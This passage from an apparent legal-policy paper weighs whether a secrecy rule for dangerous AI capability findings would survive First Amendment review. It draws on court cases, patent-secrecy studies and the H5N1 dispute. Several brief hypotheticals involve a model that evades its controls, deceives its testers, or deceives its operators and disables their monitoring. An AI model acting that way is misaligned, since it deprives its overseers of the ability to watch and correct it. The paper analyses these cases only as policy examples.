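*Holder* was controversial even within those limits. Cole (2013), who had argued the case against the government, thought the Court appeared to "retreat dramatically" from its earlier protection of speech that might further violence. Margulies (2011), in *Advising Terrorism*, responded to such critics and described the decision as allowing Congress to limit the "human capital" of groups like Hamas. If Margulies is right, the decision depends heavily on who receives the help, and the readers of a scientific paper include the engineers who will repair the cipher.

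Deference also has limits. The Court said in *Holder* that it defers to the government on facts but not on the meaning of the First Amendment, and in *Twitter* the judges studied evidence about one company's report. Under the model rule there may be no judgment to defer to, because a finding becomes secret before anyone has assessed it, and Congress can't have assessed a flaw that a model discovered years after the vote. In *TikTok* the justices stressed "the inherent narrowness" of their ruling, which concerned one named company that officials had negotiated with for two years. They also declined to consider the government's classified evidence, which Justice Gorsuch welcomed, writing that secret evidence raises obvious constitutional concerns. An agency trying to keep a finding secret would have to rely on such evidence in nearly every case.

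The argument about recipes holds for people who intend to help criminals. The publisher in *Rice* had conceded that it intended criminals to use its book, and the 1999 law requires intent or knowledge. But the model rule would punish someone who published a flaw to make banks fix it. The Supreme Court has also refused to treat technical instruction as mere conduct. In *Holder*, the government argued that it was regulating conduct, and the Court answered that a law regulates content if its application depends on whether speech imparts a "specific skill".

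Congress would also have to explain why narrower tools are not enough. It can already punish people who knowingly help attackers. It could require laboratories to secure dangerous findings against theft, and companies that run models to refuse requests for attacks on common ciphers. The government can bind its contractors by agreement. In 2026 the laboratories reported their encryption findings without any such rule. The government would reply that voluntary reporting depends on a few cooperative companies and does nothing about a careless student. That may justify a duty to report, but it does not justify requiring everyone who knows about a finding to stay silent indefinitely.

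On balance, the researchers have the better argument against the rule as drafted. The government's cases support deferring to a specific judgment about a specific danger, but the rule would make information secret from its creation without requiring any such judgment.

### Gravity discounted by improbability

Some people will object to these tests because they think the law should consider how terrible a catastrophe would be, even if a finding has only a small chance of helping to cause it. The Supreme Court accepted reasoning of this kind in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the case of eleven leaders of the American Communist Party.

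After a nine-month trial, a jury convicted the defendants in *Dennis v. United States* of conspiring to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government. All but one received five years in prison. Under the precedents, the government could punish such speech only if it created a "clear and present danger". According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case, the government had offered no evidence that revolution was a present danger, which left the appeals judge, Learned Hand, in a dilemma, and he asked instead how long a government that has discovered a conspiracy must wait before it acts.

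Hand answered that courts must ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability," justifies as much restriction of speech as is necessary to avoid the danger. Chief Justice Vinson adopted this rule in an opinion that three other justices joined. He wrote that Congress could prevent even an attempt at revolution that was doomed from the start, so the probability of success could not be the criterion. He also acknowledged that the standard was "not a neat, mathematical formulary."

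Some arithmetic is still useful because the rule resembles an expected-value calculation. It multiplies the probability that publication causes a harm by the size of that harm, then compares the result with the harm from silence. Every number in this table is invented. The table assumes that suppressing any of the three findings would itself cause 50 deaths, because people would build defences later.

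| Invented finding | Chance that publishing it causes the harm | Deaths if it does | Expected deaths | Result if silence costs 50 lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on how a model evaded its controls | 1 in 10 million | 1 billion | 100 | Suppress |
| Partial attack on a common cipher | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 10 | Publish |
| Working attack on hospital equipment, before any repair | 95 in 100, within days | 200 | 190 | Suppress |

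The calculation suppresses the safety report, which almost certainly harms nobody, and releases the partial attack, which is 100,000 times more likely to kill someone. It does so because the imagined catastrophe is so large. If an expert for the researchers persuades the judge that the true probability is 1 in 100 million, the expected deaths fall to 10 and the report can be published. If the government then replies that the catastrophe could kill all eight billion people, the expected deaths rise to 80 and the report is suppressed again. Nobody can measure probabilities that small, so the outcome depends on who makes the last guess. An official who is allowed to assume a big enough disaster can justify suppressing almost anything. Judge Warren's "disparity of risk" in the *Progressive* case had the same defect.

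The calculation can also favour publication. Suppose other laboratories would read the safety report and fix the same fault in their models, reducing the chance of the billion deaths by 1 in 5 million. Publication would then prevent 200 expected deaths and cause 100. When the possible harm is this large, small probabilities matter both for and against publication, and secrecy is the cautious choice only if one ignores what other people would have done with the information.

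Stewart's test rules out this reasoning. A chance of 1 in 10 million is far from "surely", however many people might die, so the report could be published. The partial attack could be published too. Of the three, only the attack on hospital equipment might justify an order against publication, because the harm is nearly certain and would follow within days. The judge would still need proof of those facts.

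Stewart's test also has a drawback when harm is delayed. Suppose a recipe for a disease has a 90 per cent chance of causing a million deaths, but only after two years of laboratory work. A strict reading would allow publication because the harm, though very likely, is not immediate. Few judges would accept that result. Some would probably say that the damage is immediate because the recipe can't be recalled once it is online. That exception seems reasonable if the government must still prove that the harm is highly likely. Without that condition, judges would again have to guess about tiny risks.

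*Dennis* is in any case a weak foundation for the model rule. The jury in that case found that the defendants intended to overthrow the government, whereas the model rule covers researchers with no bad intent. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Court held that the state may punish advocacy of crime only when it is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. *Brandenburg* does not settle how to treat technical recipes, but it replaced the *Dennis* test for advocacy, which discounted a harm by its improbability. In *Stevens*, the Court called it "startling and dangerous" to decide whether speech is protected by weighing its value against its harm to society. Even Hand's test allows only the restriction "necessary to avoid the danger". If a foreign laboratory is about to publish the same flaw, suppressing it in the United States avoids very little of the danger, however great the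 harm.

### Which narrower rules might stand

A categorical ban on publishing data about dangerous AI capabilities would almost certainly violate the First Amendment if applied to independent researchers. It would be overbroad and probably vague, and it would apply without an official finding that a particular publication was dangerous. Greater judicial deference to the executive would not fix these problems, because the ban would cover so much harmless data.

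The model rule's ban on operational details would probably fail as written, but it could survive if Congress rewrote it. The new version would need to exempt published information, let researchers consult lawyers and outside experts, end the secrecy once repairs were complete, and make the government promptly prove the danger to a court. It would be most likely to survive as a criminal law against people who know they are publishing a working means of mass harm. A court would be more reluctant to issue an injunction against publication, and would probably do so only for something like the attack on hospital equipment.

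A short first look has a somewhat better than even chance of surviving if it covers the same narrow details. Suppose researchers must send the agency their paper ten days before publication, and may publish on the eleventh day unless the government has persuaded a judge to extend the delay. They may warn the banks at any time. This is still a prior restraint, and the Court in *Near* warned against making publishers clear their work with officials. But it would have the safeguards of *Freedman*, and ten days is a modest burden on most scientific papers. The rule would probably fail if it applied to every evaluation of a frontier model, or if the agency could extend the delay by itself. The first look that the NSA reportedly considered in 2026 had no known deadline.

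Conditions on funding or access are the safest legally, because a researcher can decline them and study something else. The government may require a laboratory to keep classified tests secret in exchange for access to them, or fund research on condition that an agency reviews the results. Such a condition becomes doubtful when it covers work outside the programme, as in the case about AIDS funding, or unclassified results that the laboratory produced itself. If the government required silence as a condition of releasing any frontier model, few laboratories could realistically refuse, and a court would have good reason to treat the condition as a compulsory licence.

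## Effects on safety research and its publication

A secrecy rule that courts upheld could still make AI more dangerous if it stopped people from looking for faults in models or from telling those who could fix them. There is no direct evidence on this, because the United States has never applied such a rule to AI. The nearest evidence comes from surveys, secret patents and research on dangerous germs.

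### How the rule could discourage safety work

The model rule punishes only people who have reason to believe that their information falls within the secret category. Careful testing gives researchers that reason, so the legally safest course is to leave a suspicion untested. For example, a researcher who vaguely suspects that a model could attack hospital equipment has nothing definite to report. If the researcher spends a month building a convincing test and the attack works, they must report it within seven days and could go to prison for discussing it with a colleague at another university.

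Companies would also have less reason to test. Tests for dangerous capabilities cost money and can delay a release, and companies run them partly so they can tell customers and regulators what they found. Under the broad wording, a company could not announce even a reassuring result. Congress could require the tests, but it could not easily make companies do them thoroughly. A model may fail a task until someone gives it better tools or instructions, so a half-hearted test can miss a dangerous capability and still look complete.

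Outside researchers catch mistakes in published results. If the laboratory's model solves 31 of 40 code-breaking problems, another team might find that ten of the solutions were in its training data, or might raise the score to 38 with better tools. Nobody outside could do either if the problems and the score were secret. The agency's scientists could repeat the test, but outside researchers couldn't check their work.

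Many of the people who do this checking are employed by universities, nonprofits and foreign institutes, and many are not American. If the agency required clearances, most of them would have to stop. Even without that requirement, a university with students from many countries might avoid the subject, as Enrico Fermi did in his Chicago classroom in the 1940s.

The rule would also benefit a company that preferred not to disclose its findings. If its model had deceived its testers, the company could report this to the agency and then truthfully tell journalists that the law forbade it to comment. Congress could punish companies that claimed secrecy in bad faith, but the rule is worded so broadly that the claim would usually be correct.

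### What secrecy could do for safety research

Some researchers would welcome legal protection for withholding a dangerous result. At present they may have to resist a journal that wants the full method or an employer that wants publicity, and a legal duty to withhold the result would settle such disputes.

A born-classified rule would also bind rival laboratories. Two laboratories that find the same flaw may each fear that the other will publish first and take the credit, but neither would gain by hurrying if both had to wait. The agency would need to record who found what and when, much as the American committee that held back fission papers in 1940 preserved their original dates.

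If the same secrecy duty bound approved testers at every laboratory, they could also compare complete results. Without that duty, a company that finds a dangerous method has good reason not to send it to a competitor, who might leak or use it. The model rule limits sharing to colleagues in the same organisation, but Congress could change that.

None of these benefits requires secrecy from the moment of creation. Laboratories could get most of them through contracts or agreed delays, and cryptographers cooperated with the NSA's voluntary review in the 1980s. The argument for compulsion depends on the assumption that some people would not cooperate voluntarily.

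### What machine-learning researchers think

The most relevant survey, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), dates from September and October 2019. It covered researchers who had had papers accepted at two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 people contacted, 524 (17 per cent) answered at least part of it.

Of those asked, 59 per cent agreed that research institutions should practise prepublication review (20 per cent strongly and 39 per cent somewhat). This is limited evidence of support for a secrecy rule, because the question described a "strong norm or policy" of seriously discussing the ethics of publishing, which an institution would apply to its own work. The question did not mention a government agency or a penalty.

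Other answers suggest that many researchers would dislike the agency's role. When rating their trust in organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal), respondents working in the United States gave the American military an average of 0.73. The American public had given it 1.56. The researchers gave scientific associations more than 2.

Zhang and colleagues found that 84 per cent of respondents thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22 per cent said the same of the trained model. In most cases, the narrow wording of the model rule would be compatible with both views, but the broad wording would not.

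These opinions predate the public release of ChatGPT, and models have since found real weaknesses in encryption, so researchers may now be more willing to withhold results. A more recent survey, *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), asked about making reviews and rejected manuscripts public, so it gives little evidence of researchers' views on publishing dangerous findings.

### What secret patents show

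Economists have measured the effects of compulsory secrecy most closely in patents. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office put about 11,200 applications under secrecy orders. It lifted nearly all of them in November 1945, so an invention could stay secret for anywhere from a few months to five years, depending on when its application was filed.

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this difference to study how prolonged secrecy affects later work, comparing secret patents with public ones of the same age and technical class. Among firms without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. Applications that officials considered for secrecy but did not make secret showed no such pattern, which suggests that secrecy itself caused it.

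Firms that received many secrecy orders also tended to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without government contracts. Gross could not be certain whether the firms had stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents. He leaned towards the first because large firms, which can usually switch from patents to trade secrets more easily, changed less.

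The best evidence that secrecy can do little damage to research comes from the wartime contractors. They could ask permission to share secret inventions with suppliers and others who needed them, and Gross found no detectable loss of later citations to their patents. A default-secrecy rule might therefore do much less damage if it let approved researchers exchange results across organisations.

The orders also kept inventions secret. New technical words from the titles of secret patents, such as "radar" and "fission", became much more common in print once the orders ended. Gross's *The manifold impacts of compulsory invention secrecy* adds that some established firms may even gain from secrecy, because it deprives their competitors of information. A leading AI company could benefit in the same way.

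Modern secrecy orders seem to have a larger effect. De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied orders on patents filed between 1982 and 2000. Nobody can cite an invention that is still secret, so they studied the older patents that the secret inventions built on. They matched 1,313 of these older patents with 3,176 similar ones that had led to public inventions instead and had received the same number of citations up to the date of the secrecy order.

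While the orders were in force, the first group led to 40 per cent fewer later inventions than the second. The gap remained after the orders ended and also appeared among firms outside the defence industry. *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2018) examined the reverse change, a law that shortened the secrecy of ordinary American patent applications by about two years. According to de Rassenfosse and colleagues' summary of a later version, more information then flowed from patents to other inventors.

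Evidence from patent secrecy orders is only indirect evidence about AI safety. A secrecy order also denies the inventor a patent, so some of the decline in follow-on inventions may come from the loss of commercial rights, which matter little to most safety researchers. Officials imposed these orders one invention at a time, whereas a default-secrecy rule would cover a whole subject. Patent citations also do not distinguish between preventing further work on a weapon, which is a success, and preventing work on a defence, which is a harm.

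### Restrictions on research with dangerous germs

After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, Congress tightened control over laboratories that hold the most dangerous germs and toxins. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University then compared how many papers each million dollars of funding had produced before and after 2002. *Pathogen Security* gives their figures:

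| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Research on the unregulated bacterium *Klebsiella* also became more expensive, so the laws cannot explain the whole change. If costs would otherwise have risen as they did for *Klebsiella*, they rose by a further factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola. These figures may still overstate the effect of the laws, because the comparison did not adjust for changes in the kind of research. The total number of papers on the regulated germs rose because the government was spending far more on research into them.

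According to CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show That the USA PATRIOT Act*, the laws also restricted international collaboration. The laws mainly controlled who could handle the germs and did not make results secret, so the study is better evidence about the effects of excluding people than about those of withholding papers. It also shows that a heavily regulated field can keep growing with enough public money. Independent AI safety researchers could not count on a similar increase in funding.

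### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The best-known modern dispute about withholding science concerned H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infected people but often killed them when it did. By January 2012, laboratories had confirmed 577 human cases, 340 of them fatal, according to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*. Some scientists thought the true death rate was lower because nobody was counting mild infections. The virus did not spread easily between people, and virologists wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so.

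Two teams funded by the American government found that modified bird flu viruses could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and sent a paper to *Science*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent a similar paper to *Nature*.

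American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers. In December the board unanimously recommended that the journals leave out the details someone would need to repeat the experiments. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) notes that the board had no legal power over the authors or the journals. In January 2012 the lead scientists and 37 colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days while governments and researchers discussed what to do, but the pause lasted a year.

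The board wanted to give the missing details only to people with a proven need for them, such as health officials watching for the same mutations in wild birds. This plan failed because one of the laboratories was Dutch, the journals had readers everywhere and, as *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity* explains, no authority was able and willing to decide who should receive the full papers. Classifying the papers was also impractical because both teams had worked in open laboratories. In February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization in Geneva and called for full publication.

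In March the board considered revised manuscripts and changed its advice, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and by 12 votes to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Its members now thought the research less dangerous than it had first appeared. One of them, Ken Berns, gave a further reason in *One Study, Two Paths*: "they found out they couldn't make redaction work". *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

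An AI agency could face the same problem with a flaw in a widely used cipher. It could easily tell the finders to stay silent, but someone would still have to decide which banks, software companies and foreign governments should hear about the flaw, and get the details to them safely. The draft rule does not cover this. If Congress wanted such a rule, it would need to set up a channel for these disclosures before the first dangerous finding.

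The American government later put more effort into reviewing experiments before they began. From 2012, federal agencies had to look closely at funding proposals that combined any of 15 dangerous germs and toxins with any of seven worrying effects, such as making a germ spread more easily. Epstein reports that a 2013 framework for H5N1 experiments allowed funding only if researchers expected to share the results widely. Officials were to reject a project whose results had to stay secret, rather than fund it and suppress the paper. These policies covered only government-funded research, so a similar one for AI would miss most of the work at frontier companies.

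### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also had to satisfy his own government. Dutch officials had no law that let them block his paper outright, so they told him he needed a licence under European export rules to send it to *Science*. Those rules exempt fundamental research. Fouchier described his work that way, but at other times he said he was looking for ways to prevent or treat bird flu.

He applied under protest. Publishing without a licence could have brought him up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). The government granted the licence in April 2012.

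Erasmus then challenged the requirement in court. In September 2013 a district court ruled that the government was entitled to demand a licence. In mid-2015 an appeals court annulled that ruling because Erasmus already had its licence and so had no cause for complaint. The appeals court did not decide whether the research was fundamental or whether the government could require a licence for a scientific paper.

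Fouchier had therefore lost his chance of an answer by obeying the law. The political scientist Koos van der Bruggen, who had worked on biosecurity at the Dutch academy of sciences, told Arms Control Law that scientists still generally assumed they needed a licence. He also recalled that Fouchier, who had already announced his first results in Malta, had stopped discussing the disputed details in public. Nobody had settled whether researchers needed permission for conference talks and emails.

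### Laws that require AI companies to publish

A default-secrecy rule would forbid companies to disclose some findings, but other laws already require them to disclose information about dangerous capabilities. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a yearly account of how they manage catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, including the results and whether outside evaluators took part, as ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence* explains.

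Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that these reports are exempt from public-records requests. The state may share them with the legislature or the federal government, but according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it must first consider risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

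New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The firm warned that both laws might conflict with President Trump's efforts to limit state regulation of AI.

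Both states let companies redact what they publish for security reasons. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* lists trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and compliance with other laws among New York's permitted grounds. A company that redacts its report on a model must describe what kind of information it removed and why. It must also keep the full text for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Readers at least learn that something is missing, and officials may be able to check later whether the reason was genuine.

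The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that make the most capable models promise to give the EU's AI Office a safety report on each model by the time they release it. They also promise to publish summaries where these would help others assess or reduce the risks, leaving out details that would weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. The code allows companies to omit information from the AI Office's copy if national security law requires it.

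### When the orders conflict

Under the narrow wording, a company could usually comply with every authority's rules by publishing its risk assessment, redacting the technical details of any attack and citing national security as the reason.

The broad wording would make this nearly impossible, because the results that California requires the company to publish would be secret. A description of the redaction might be secret too, since "we removed evidence that the model can break encryption" is data about the model's ability. California also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that had found a serious danger therefore couldn't publish an accurate summary without breaking the secrecy rule, or a reassuring one without breaking California law.

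A company could be required to report an incident to California before the federal agency has decided whether the company may tell anyone else. Suppose the company discovers on 1 March that a model in use has deceived its operators and disabled their monitoring, in a way that counts as a critical safety incident. It must tell the federal agency by 8 March and California by 16 March, but the agency has until early April to decide. If lives are in immediate danger, California's deadline is 2 March.

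A valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, so the company would probably stay silent and explain itself to California later. It would be in a weaker position if a court then struck down the federal rule. Congress could avoid the problem by letting companies report confidentially to state safety offices.

The conflict with European law would be harder to resolve. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model and, if a company refuses, fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code of practice has a national security exception that helps with the reports companies promise under the code, but European courts need not accept an American secrecy law as a reason to refuse a formal demand. The company might have to choose between a fine in Europe and prosecution at home, or stop selling the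 model in Europe.

### When secrecy gives defenders time

Secrecy about a flaw is useful if defenders can repair it before attackers find it, and harmful if it delays the repair too long. The flaw in the banks' cipher can illustrate when secrecy does more good than harm. All the figures here are invented, because nobody knows how quickly others would rediscover a flaw that an AI model has found.

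If the laboratory publishes everything at once, experts everywhere help with the repair and the banks finish in 120 days, but attackers know about the flaw the whole time. If it warns only the banks, they take 180 days. Under the model rule it must wait 30 days for the agency's permission before it can warn them, so they finish on day 210. If the agency lets only people with security clearances do the work, they finish on day 360. The table shows how many days attackers would know about the flaw before the banks finished repairing it.

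| Attackers rediscover the flaw on | Publish at once | Warn the banks privately | Wait 30 days, then warn the banks | Cleared staff only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | 120 | 150 | 180 | 330 |
| Day 90 | 120 | 90 | 120 | 270 |
| Day 150 | 120 | 30 | 60 | 210 |
| Day 240 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Day 400 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping a flaw secret is better than publishing it if secrecy delays the repair by less time than attackers need to find the flaw themselves. A private warning delays the repair by 60 days, so it is better than publication if attackers need more than 60 days. The 30-day wait raises this threshold to 90 days, and using only cleared staff raises it to 240.

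The length of the repair also matters. If the banks need only a software update that takes ten days whether or not the flaw is public, publication exposes them for ten days. Under secrecy, the 30-day wait means they finish on day 40, which is worse than publication unless attackers need more than 30 days to find the flaw. But if the banks must replace equipment over 1,000 days, publication exposes them for 1,000 days. The 30-day wait then matters little, and if secrecy holds for a year, they are exposed for 335 fewer days. The encryption weaknesses of 2026 seem closer to this second case, since even the companies that found them did not expect to finish moving their own systems until 2027.

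In this example, the compulsory wait is never better than a private warning, because it only adds delay. The rule can help only if the laboratory would otherwise have published the flaw or let it leak. That might justify a law against reckless publication, but such a law should let finders immediately warn the people who can fix the flaw.

The comparison leaves out some complications. Attackers may need months to turn a published flaw into a working attack, which favours publication. They may also work out a secret flaw by studying its fix, which doesn't clearly favour either publication or secrecy. Some dangers also have no fix. If a model designs a poison with no antidote or prospect of one, secrecy helps until someone else discovers it, and publishing the recipe would help almost nobody.

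The table also does not fit a safety failure, such as a model that learns to disable its monitoring. Other companies' models may develop the same fault without any attacker, so secrecy mainly delays those companies in fixing it.
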